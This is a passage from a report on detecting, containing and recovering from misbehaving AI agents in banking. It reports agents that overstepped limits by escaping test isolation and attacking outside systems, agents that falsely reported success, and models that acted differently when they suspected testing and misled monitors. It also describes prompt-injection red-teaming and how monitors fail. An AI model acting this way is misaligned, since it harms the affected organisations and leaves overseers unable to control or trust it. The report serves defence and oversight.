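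A firm shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success when they have failed. For example, an invoice agent might report that it paid a supplier when the payment gateway had refused the payment, and only an independent record would show that the supplier hadn't been paid.

### Fixed rules and statistical baselines

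The simplest detector is a fixed rule. The bank could raise an alarm whenever the agent requests two payments for the same invoice, or repeats the same call ten times. Such rules are cheap, work instantly and are easy to explain to an auditor. Their error rate depends on the rule, and they miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't think of.

A firm can build a statistical baseline of what the agent usually does and flag departures from it. The invoice agent makes about 800 payments on an ordinary day, averaging £750, so 800 payments in one hour would stand out. The baseline has to allow for the end of the month, when 5,000 payments in a day are normal.

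*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that starts this way, which Google was offering to some customers in preview by September 2026. A quick statistical scan covers all traffic, and a language model then examines the unusual sessions. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks a rule, but the pattern could mean that someone is copying the company's data. The system doesn't discover agents that lack the required logging, so a bank's dashboard could show no anomalies while an unmonitored agent is running.

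Detectors need to examine what tool calls contain. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded sessions, some normal and some attacked. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that used only the tool's name, the length of the response and a numerical code for the inputs scored about 0.64. The best detector that used the text of the inputs and responses scored 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal ones.

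The text helped because most of the attacks changed what the calls contained but not which tools were called. Small changes were still hard to spot. One of Zavrak's weaker detectors caught 37% of the 57 attacked sessions in which the attacker altered only the inputs. Replacing one payee number with another is an attack of this kind, which is a good reason for the gateway to check payees against its own list.

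Results also varied greatly between datasets. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same type of detector caught 64.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27.4% of normal sessions. Zavrak cites an earlier system that flagged two-thirds of harmless activity.

### The order of calls

The invoice agent should read an invoice, look up the contract, look up the payee and then request payment. If it requests payment without first looking up the contract, the request is suspicious even if the amount is ordinary.

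TraceAegis, one system that Zavrak reviews, compares each session with templates of this kind. Its reported F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, is above 0.94 out of 1. However, someone has to prepare labelled templates for every scenario, which is practical for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that does whatever employees ask.

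An attack can also produce a normal sequence of calls, for example when a dishonest supplier sends a false invoice and the agent performs every usual step before paying it. In Zavrak's own experiments, adding the links between calls raised the score only from 0.896 to 0.917 at best, because the suspicious material was in the text.

### Comparing actions with the assigned task

A detector can instead check whether each action serves the agent's assigned task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier reviews riskier actions before they happen and can block them.

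The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and removes the material returned by tools because it might contain a prompt injection. The drawback is that the classifier cannot always trace a detail to its source. In a bank, a similar checker might be unable to determine whether the agent had copied a payee number from the supplier list or invented it.

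A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check then reviews whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together flagged 0.4%. Adding the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

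In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Comparing an agent's actions with its task therefore works best when the task is precise. "Pay invoice 20417 if it matches the contract" leaves much less to interpret than "sort out this supplier's account".

Later tests gave very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a coding study, while paid testers reviewing the same commands blocked 13.6%. But BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which the system that includes the classifier missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (115 of 142) and wrongly blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. That test varied how many things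 an action affected and how risky it was. A bank should therefore measure a detector on its own agents' tasks before relying on a published rate.

### Reading a model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, which determine what it produces next. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations what the model is about to do. Barclays has built a research system that works this way (Mannix, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, October 2026).

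*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes the Barclays system, which reads activations from several layers of the model before each step and averages them over the last 32 tokens. A sparse autoencoder breaks the result into features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as passwords. One probe then estimates whether the next step needs a tool, and another estimates whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk.

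Risk here means how consequential an action is, not whether it is wrong. Looking up data is low risk, while logging in, sending a message or running a command is high risk. The theft of confidential data through a look-up tool could therefore be rated as less risky than a legitimate email.

With GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, the risk probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls and wrongly rated 18 of 876 low-risk calls as high-risk. A probe that read the raw activations was more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the separate features because an auditor can inspect what set off a warning.

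The risk probe's agreement with the correct risk level fell from 90.3% to 46.6% when tested on a second benchmark without retraining. In one trading example, it rated all five steps high risk, including a simple look-up of account information.

The risk probe would add little to the invoice agent's controls, since the gateway already identifies payment requests as consequential. The other probe could be more useful because it can reveal an omitted tool call, such as a failure to check a contract before paying. It flagged about three-quarters of the cases in which the model failed to make a required tool call, but it also signalled a need for a tool in 23% of steps that didn't require one.

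A bank can use this method only if it can read the model's activations, which usually means running an open-weight model itself. It would also have to adjust the detector to each use. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues that interpreting an internal warning signal requires knowing the agent's situation, including the actions available to it.

### Why most alarms are false

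Suppose a bank's agents together make a million tool calls a day, and ten of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch about ten harmful calls and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each alarm, the reviews will take 168 hours a day, a full day's work for more than 22 people.

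The bank could judge whole tasks instead of individual calls. Suppose the million calls belong to 20,000 tasks, and two of those tasks are bad. At the same rates, the detector would catch both and raise about 20 false alarms. About 9% of alarms would be real, and one analyst could review them all in under four hours.

This improvement depends on the detector assessing each task as a whole. An average task has 50 calls. If the bank instead checked each call separately and flagged any task with at least one alarm, it would wrongly flag about 975 tasks, assuming the errors were independent.

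Judging a whole task also takes longer. Zavrak's detectors classify a session only after it has ended, when a payment may already have been sent. The bank can use precise rules to stop individual payments immediately and judge whole tasks afterwards to find what the rules missed.

The published detectors are well short of 99% and 0.1%. If their measured rates held at this bank, a day would look like this:

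| Detector | Unit judged | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 99% and 0.1% | Call | 9.9 of 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Hypothetical, 99% and 0.1% | Task | 2 of 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Anthropic's two-stage classifier | Call | 8.3 of 10 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Zavrak's best detector, first dataset | Task | 1.9 of 2 | 1,420 | 0.1% |
| Same type of detector, second dataset | Task | 1.3 of 2 | 5,480 | 0.02% |

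Security teams already have too many alerts. Fatouros and colleagues cite industry surveys which found that about two-thirds of teams couldn't keep up, and that most breaches followed alerts nobody had investigated.

Detection is easier when the fault is common. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a simple statistical detector that flagged 10% of sessions found 72% of the false reports of success. Half its alarms were correct, which implies that about 7% of the sessions contained a false report. The strongest language model tested as a judge found only 13% of the false reports at the same flagging rate. A bank may therefore get useful results sooner by looking for its agents' ordinary mistakes than by looking for rare attacks.

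OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents shows that the number of alerts can be manageable. According to IT Brief Australia, the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months and received about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. But nobody can count the incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed, so a low number of alerts doesn't prove that the agents behaved well.

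### When normal behaviour keeps changing

An agent that chooses its own steps may look up a contract twice because an invoice is ambiguous, or search for a supplier by name after a search by number fails. Such departures from the usual pattern of tool use are often signs that the agent is working as intended.

A detector may also learn the tasks in its training data instead of the signs of an attack. In Zavrak's tests, a detector without access to the text scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 on tasks it had not seen. A bank that tests a detector on invoice tasks from its training data could therefore see a high score, then find the detector little better than guessing when the agent starts handling refunds.

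Updates cause a similar problem. If a new version of the model makes six calls per invoice instead of four, every session may look anomalous right after the update. Relearning the baseline from live traffic would stop the alarms, but it would also treat any new misbehaviour as normal. The bank could instead run the new version on several thousand past invoices in an isolated copy of its systems, and have employees examine how its behaviour differs from the old version's before the agent handles real payments.

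Anomalous tool use is easier to detect when an agent's task is narrow. The invoice agent has four tools and starts a new session for each invoice, so a few lines can describe its normal behaviour: it reads one invoice, checks one contract and one payee, and requests at most one payment. No similarly short description would cover a general office assistant with 40 tools. Tight permission boundaries therefore improve detection as well as limiting the damage an agent can do.

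### Agents that customers use

A bank knows what it asked its own agent to do, but when an outside agent logs in to a customer's account, the bank receives only a login and a series of requests. It has no record of the customer's instructions and no access to the model.

A bank has to establish whether the customer authorised a transaction, regardless of whether a person or software submitted it. Very fast requests or perfectly regular pauses may show that software is acting, but a customer's agent paying the rent could behave in the same way as a thief's agent using a stolen password. An unfamiliar payee and an unusually large amount are better evidence of fraud than speed, and the bank can ask the customer to confirm such a payment on a separate device.

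The bank also has fewer ways to respond to an outside agent. It can suspend its own agent's credentials without affecting anyone else's, but freezing a customer's account to stop an outside agent also locks out the customer.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

The bank can slow an agent down, suspend it or stop the whole service. Slowing it is useful when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example of a hijacked agent making a £2,000 payment every ten seconds, the bank would lose £480,000 while waiting 40 minutes for a manager. If software cut the pace to one payment every five minutes, the bank would lose £16,000 in that time.

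Slowing the agent by mistake also delays legitimate payments. On the busiest day of the month, the agent makes about 208 payments an hour if it works around the clock. The slower pace allows 12, so an hour spent clearing a false alarm would delay payment of nearly 200 invoices. The bank would probably recover by the next day, but a false alarm that stopped all customer payments could take it outside its impact tolerance.

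With the costs assumed for that example, suspending the agent is worthwhile if an alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. The hypothetical detector's alarms about whole tasks are genuine 9% of the time, well above that threshold. Its alarms about single calls fall just below it, and suspending an agent for each of them would cause about 1,000 mistaken suspensions a day, at a cost of £5 million. Neither kind of alarm is close to the 91% needed to justify shutting down the payment system.

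Anthropic tries to limit the disruption from false alarms. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person to step in, or ends the session if nobody is available. If every false alarm ended the session, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would end about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions, assuming independent errors.

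For payments, the bank can instead block the suspicious invoice until an employee reopens it, as it does after a refused approval. It can also suspend the agent if several invoices trigger alarms within a few minutes.

Fatouros and colleagues also let software act alone when a response is reversible and require a person's approval when it is severe and hard to reverse. They add a middle tier for ambiguous cases, in which the detector's confidence determines whether a person has to decide.

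OSFI gives compatible advice. It suggests that institutions use AI for behaviour-based detection, for sorting alerts and for automating responses.

OSFI was writing mainly about outside attackers, though, and its list omits the task each agent was carrying out, which is the record that matters most for a bank's own agents. OSFI also calls for "robust validation and monitoring" of AI but sets no acceptable rate of misses or false alarms. A bank could install behaviour-based detection, connect it to its security systems and still not know how many bad payments by its own agents the detection would catch.

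## How can a firm test that containment and recovery work?

Containment means stopping a compromised system or misbehaving agent and keeping it from reaching anything further. A bank may have permission boundaries, alarms and a written plan for this and still not know whether they work together. A containment test is an exercise that checks this with measurements, such as the number of minutes before the last bad payment goes out. In 2026, two leading AI developers and a government institute found that their own containment was weaker than they had thought.

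### The failures of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got online through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. They ran commands on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

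OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Instead, an alert about unusual activity involving credentials led investigators to the agents on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access.

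OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. The security company Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

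In the AISI case, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, so this was not an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

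| Case | What the agents reached | Missing safeguard | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, several models | Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI research cluster | Live monitoring of the tests | Alert about credentials |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's systems, including several hundred rows of production data | A check that the internet connection was closed | Review of old records in July |
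| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and a security company's database | The same check | Review of old records in July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | One company's online application | The same check | Review of old records in July |
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | The same check | Further review in August |
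| AISI, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | Real people and an open-source project, without success in the most serious attempts | Live monitoring of the tests | Alert about data leaving a test system |

Anthropic's incidents are the clearest examples of people assuming isolation without verifying it. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws to escape. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A bank therefore has to verify that its agents are isolated and repeat the check as models become more capable.

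Detection was the slowest part of the response in these cases, so a faster shutdown alone would have made little difference. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had started misbehaving three days earlier, on 25 July. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

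All of these models were carrying out hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so these cases are poor evidence of how an invoice agent would behave. Anthropic considers what the models did unlikely in ordinary use. The cases are more relevant to a bank that asks a frontier model to find flaws in a copy of its payment system, which is much the same kind of exercise.

### Checking that there is no way out

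An engineer can test the invoice agent's isolation by trying to connect from its computer to everything the agent should not reach, such as the customer database, the payroll system and a public website. Every attempt should fail. The engineer also records whether each attempt set off an alert, because a blocked connection may be the earliest warning of a real attack.

Permitted connections need testing too. OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the package service, which had its own connection to the internet. If the invoice agent's contract tool runs on a server that can send email, someone who takes over that server can send email. The engineer therefore has to repeat the test from the server behind each of the agent's four tools.

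Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. By default, the environment should allow only one outside connection, to the model itself, and the keys for that connection should be kept elsewhere.

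Anthropic also wants the model to test its own confinement. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses. The testers then tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

A model may find routes that aren't on an engineer's checklist, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest range. A bank could run this test with a stronger model than the one that pays its invoices. If the stronger model can't get out, the bank has some margin against mistakes by the weaker model and against the next upgrade.

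The test should include a task that the agent cannot complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while looking for ways around their limits. A bank could give its agent an invoice with no matching contract and check that the agent refers it to an employee. If the agent searches for other ways to make the payment, it has a problem that ordinary invoices would not reveal.

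The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows why a bank that runs agents on a supplier's computers should not rely on the supplier's promise of isolation. The bank should test the isolation itself or obtain test results, and do so again after any change to the model, the tools or the network.

### Drills that stop an agent

A bank can rehearse a shutdown by making an agent misbehave on purpose. Suppose it connects the invoice agent to a copy of the payment system and makes it send 30 payments of £2,000 a minute, spread across many suppliers. The staff who would handle a real incident get no warning. The bank records six times:

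- when the first bad payment goes out
- when an alarm goes off
- when someone, or software with advance approval, orders the agent to stop
- when the gateway accepts the last payment
- when the agent's credentials stop working everywhere
- when staff have a complete list of the payments

The first four times give the detection, decision and containment times in the timing condition. The bank should measure containment at the gateway, because a dashboard could show that the agent has stopped while payments are still going out.

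At 30 payments a minute, each minute costs £60,000. The table assumes that the agent has made no other payments that day:

| Time until the last payment | Loss without the daily cap | Loss with the £2.5 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | £35,000 | £35,000 |
| 20 minutes | £1.2 million | £1.2 million |
| 30 minutes | £1.8 million | £1.8 million |
| 2 hours | £7.2 million | £2.5 million |
| 2.5 hours | £9 million | £2.5 million |

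The shortest time is in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. That figure excludes the time before that decision, and the system controls OpenAI's research work, which involves no queue of payments. A loss of £35,000 is therefore the bank's best case. If noticing the problem and deciding what to do took five minutes, the loss would be £335,000.

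The longest time taken to stop an agent is also OpenAI's. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 one of the company's agents reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because responders don't have to prove that something is wrong before acting. But the bank could lose £1.8 million in 30 minutes, so the invoice agent needs a much shorter limit or an automatic suspension.

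The agent reaches the daily cap after about 42 minutes, so cutting the response time from two hours to one would save nothing. Cutting it from 20 minutes to 35 seconds would save £1,165,000. A bank that cannot respond within 42 minutes would gain more from lowering the cap than from responding slightly faster.

A late-evening drill could expose a flaw in the cap. If the cap resets at midnight and the agent starts misbehaving at 11 pm, it can spend £2.5 million before midnight and another £2.5 million by about 12:42 am, so a two-hour delay would cost £5 million. The bank could prevent this by applying the cap to any 24-hour period.

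Halting the model does not necessarily cancel its access. If someone has copied the agent's token and it remains valid for ten minutes, that person could make another 300 payments, worth £600,000. Testers should therefore try to make a payment with the old token after the stop. They should also look for other copies of the agent, sub-agents still running, and queued payments.

The bank also has to know what happens if the stopping system fails. OpenAI built Control Room to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down. The bank can test its payment gateway for the same property by switching it off in the copy and confirming that no payment gets through.

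A drill should include the AI tools that the security team plans to use. Hugging Face tried to use an AI lab's model to defend itself, but the model's guardrails on cyber work obstructed the response team, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A bank could discover the same problem in advance by giving its tools realistic malicious material to analyse.

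### Attacking the agent with planted instructions

A stop drill starts after the agent has gone wrong, while a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attackers, measures how easily someone could cause that. Much of the red-teaming of an agent consists of prompt injection.

The largest published tests give some idea of what a bank might find. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and the customer database Salesforce. Their benchmark contains 6,682 tasks in 14 fields, including finance. Of these, 3,876 are attacks. The other 2,806 are legitimate tasks, which are needed because an agent could avoid all harm by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

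An automated attacker with more than 200 strategies developed the attacks and used feedback from failed attempts to improve them. People then reviewed the attacks. They are either indirect, where an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads or uses, or direct, where the agent's own user asks for something harmful. Each attack has its own check, which examines the simulated system afterwards to see, for example, whether an unauthorised payment went through.

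Every agent was vulnerable. The highest success rate for indirect attacks was 55.7%, against agents built with Google's development kit. For direct attacks it was 59.6%, against the agent OpenClaw running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks on Claude Code, the most resistant agent, succeeded about a quarter of the time. These rates are for a skilled and persistent attacker, so they don't mean that a quarter of malicious emails would succeed.

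Attacks succeeded less often in finance-related environments such as PayPal than in communication tools such as Gmail. Agents in the finance-related environments often ignored even obvious planted instructions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive these environments are.

That gives a bank only limited reassurance, because the invoice agent takes its input from email and its actions end in payments. In one of the benchmark's attacks, harmless-looking requests spread across several office applications led an agent to change a contact's details and then send money to the attacker. The fraud involving the bank's records agent and invoice agent works in a similar way, and a test of the payment tool alone would miss it.

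Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply. A tester who read only the reply would conclude that the defence had worked, so the bank should judge each attempt by what happened in the payment system.

The bank should also count how often the model is fooled separately from how often money leaves. Suppose testers send the invoice agent 200 malicious invoices. Fifty fool the model, and the gateway blocks the resulting payment in 46 of those cases. The model's failure rate is 25%, but money leaves in only four cases, or 2%. The bank can use the first figure to help choose a model and the second to measure containment. With 200 attempts, the true rate of containment failure could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

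The harness around a model can change the test results. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when it added the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses. To estimate its present risk, a bank should therefore test the agent exactly as it runs in production. To test the permission boundary, it should instead assume that the model is hostile, for example by having testers send tool calls directly to the gateway in the agent's name.

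### Testing live systems against real defenders

Drills in a copy of the bank's systems leave out much of what makes a real incident hard. In a threat-led penetration test, specialists attack the bank's live systems using the methods of criminals or states likely to target it. Britain's version is CBEST, which the Bank of England runs with the other financial authorities. In the EU, the ECB and national central banks developed the TIBER-EU framework. Article 26 of DORA requires firms that authorities select to run such tests at least every three years.

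The test begins with research into who might attack the bank and how. A red team then tries to reach agreed targets, such as the system that releases payments. A small control group at the bank knows about the test and can halt it, but the security team doesn't know. EU technical standards require the attack to last at least 12 weeks, which gives the red team time to move slowly and avoid detection. Afterwards, the red team and the security team review the attack together.

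Unlike AISI's undefended ranges, such a test can measure the whole timing condition, including whether anyone notices the attack.

A bank can include its AI agents among the systems that testers attack. Testers could register a supplier that the bank secretly controls, then email the live invoice agent a £1 invoice with planted instructions to pay £1,500. If the payment goes through, the money stays within the bank. The testers would also learn whether the security team connects the strange payment with the email that arrived minutes earlier.

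The three-year interval between tests is long given how fast AI models improve. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months, so a bank could face several new generations of attack tools before its next test. Testing more often would be expensive and would occupy the same specialists who repair flaws. It is more realistic to run smaller drills every few months between tests.

Live tests must also stop short of real damage. Testers may show that they could release a large payment but stop before doing so, which leaves the last control untested. The bank can test that control separately in a copy of the system.

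Using AI agents as the attackers would make these tests more realistic, but AISI has found that such agents can go beyond their targets. Anthropic advises testers to state what is in and out of scope and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than a claim that there is no internet access, which may be wrong. Anthropic also wants a monitor that is given the scope and ends the exercise if the model leaves it. On a bank's live network, a permission boundary should enforce the same limits.

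### Restoring a service after the agent has stopped

A payment passes through the gateway, the payment system and the ledger, and stopping an agent can leave it unfinished between any two of them. Staff then have to work out which payments went through, including genuine ones the agent was processing at the time.

They do this by reconciliation, which means comparing separate records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. For the invoice agent, the main possibilities are:

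| Gateway's log | Payment system | Ledger | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Sent | Recorded | Recover the money if the payment was wrong |
| Accepted | Waiting | Not recorded | Hold it until someone has checked the invoice |
| Accepted | Sent | Not recorded | Correct the ledger and do not pay again |
| Accepted | Unclear | Not recorded | Find out whether the money left before doing anything else |
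| No entry | Sent | Recorded | Assume that someone has bypassed the gateway |

Staff can easily make the unclear cases worse. Suppose ten genuine payments of £900 have an unknown status. If an employee resends them and the originals went through, the bank pays £9,000 too much. If she does nothing and the originals failed, ten suppliers go unpaid. The bank can reduce this risk by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject a second payment with the same reference. A drill should check that the system rejects these duplicates.

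Reconciliation is only as reliable as its most independent record, because three records from one compromised system could agree and still be wrong.

Trusted recovery means restoring a service with good reason to believe that its identities, systems, data and records are sound. For the invoice agent, the bank would issue new credentials, reinstall the agent's software from a known good copy, check suppliers' account numbers against an independent source, and finish the reconciliation. It would also delete any memory the agent keeps between sessions, because planted instructions could survive there.

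Recovery can fail when people don't yet understand the cause of an incident, as happened at OpenAI. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service, causing an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to greater privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The company then resumed its tests, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and were exchanging messages again. One OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know that the agents had been cooperating.

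The new service still connected the agents to something that could reach the internet. A bank that reinstalled its invoice agent after a prompt injection would also remain exposed if the malicious invoice were still in the inbox. Before reopening the service, testers should repeat the original attack and try variations on it.

Choosing which backup to restore is difficult when an intruder has been present for a long time. Suppose someone began changing suppliers' account numbers 20 working days before the bank noticed. Any backup from that period may contain false numbers. If the bank restores an older one, it must add back 20 days of genuine changes and check about 16,000 invoices, 800 for each day.

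A bank can rehearse recovery by having testers change 20 account numbers in a copy of its records over several weeks. The recovery team then restores the service without knowing which numbers are false. If the team restores everything in three hours but finds only 14 of the changes, the recovery was fast, but the bank can't trust the restored records.

The bank should also count the service as recovered only when its data are reliable, because the PRA treats a service running on unreliable data as outside its tolerance. If the tolerance is six hours, a recovery that needs three hours to restart payments and another five to reconcile them takes eight hours and fails the test. The bank may be able to do some of that work in parallel, and a drill would show how much.

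### Rebuilding from bare machines or using a stand-in

More severe attacks could damage the systems a bank would normally use to recover. In July Bailey wrote that the Bank of England was considering whether the present recovery standard was adequate, or whether to expect more from certain systems critical to Britain's financial stability. He gave two examples, neither of which is yet a requirement.

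The first is a "bare metal rebuild" in an isolated environment. The bank starts with machines that have no software on them, installs everything from trusted copies and then restores its data. This removes malicious software hidden in the old operating systems, which an ordinary restoration might leave in place.

Such a rebuild requires installation files, encryption keys and instructions that are available when the main network is not, and people may overlook these until they need them. A useful test therefore bars the team from that network and measures how long it takes to process the first correct payment. If the only copy of a password is on a server that the exercise treats as destroyed, the team will find out during the test.

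Bailey's other example is a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum level of service while the main system is down. It might handle wages and urgent bills but not new loans. A bank might need one because rebuilding the main system could take days, far longer than a tolerance measured in hours.

A stand-in would need a copy of customers' balances. If its latest copy were four hours old, a customer who had emptied an account three hours ago could spend the same money again. The bank could limit such losses by capping payments, but before returning to the main system it would still have to reconcile everything the stand-in had done. The stand-in would also offer little protection if it ran the same software as the main system, with the same flaws.

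A group of employees stands in for the invoice agent. They could not keep up with a full day's invoices, but the 60 most urgent might take them only ten hours. A drill can show whether the bank can identify those 60 without the agent and whether enough people still know how to pay them.

### How a passed test can mislead

Anthropic's internal research model seemed to behave well when it stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. A good result from a single drill could mislead a bank in the same way.

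Running more test attacks helps, but it cannot prove that an agent will never fail. If an agent resists all 300 independent attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that failure rate, about ten of every 1,000 attacks would succeed. The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test, but attackers will look for methods that the testers didn't try.

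Agents may act differently when they think they are being tested. In a re-creation of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. A containment test is more reliable if its outcome depends on the boundary rather than on the agent's good behaviour.

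Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company developed them after the incidents.

Developers can also replay past failures to see whether new controls would stop them. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases of a model misbehaving during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Replays are a good way to confirm a fix, but they cover only failures already found.

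A bank that tests every agent on its inventory can still miss some if the inventory is incomplete. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it reviewed roughly 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident, because the review left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, and an automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. The wider search found no other cases as serious as the four.

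A test result applies only to the model, tools, permissions and network that the bank tested. The bank could treat the result as expired after the next significant change or after a fixed period, such as three months.

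## Which risks can no single firm contain?

A bank's invoice agent could pass every test, and the bank could still be unable to pay its suppliers because the company that hosts its payment software has failed. The same failure might stop payments at 20 other banks, and none of them could repair it. Firms can also harm one another while defending themselves, for example if many stop sending payments on the same morning. Central banks call such risks systemic because they can disrupt the whole financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well.

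### How separate suppliers can share a weakness

Banks often buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on any one company. Suppose a hypothetical bank buys five services from five unrelated companies:

| Service | Cloud provider behind it | Identity provider behind it | AI model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment processing | Cloud 1 | Login 1 | None |
| Fraud checks | Cloud 1 | Login 1 | Model X |
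| Backups | Cloud 1 | Login 1 | None |
| Customer support | Cloud 2 | Login 1 | Model X |
| Invoice reading | Cloud 2 | Login 1 | Model X |

The bank's direct suppliers depend on some of the same companies, even though the list of suppliers looks varied. If Cloud 1 fails, the bank loses both its payments and the backups it would use to recover. An identity provider confirms who is logging in to other companies' systems, so an attacker who took over Login 1 might be able to enter all five services with logins that look valid. If the developer of Model X withdrew it, three services would stop or get worse.

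Suppliers can share a weakness even if they are separate companies. If all five suppliers used the same open-source component to read files, one flaw in it would expose them all, and each would have to install the patch separately.

A bank can ask its suppliers whom they depend on, but they may not know what lies several layers down. Even a complete map of its own suppliers wouldn't show that 30 other banks rely on Login 1, because the bank can't see what its competitors use. An authority could discover this by combining many banks' maps.

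A small company can be critical if enough banks rely on it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors risks to the British financial system as a whole. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee wanted authorities to assess how resilient smaller technology providers, as well as the largest ones, should be.

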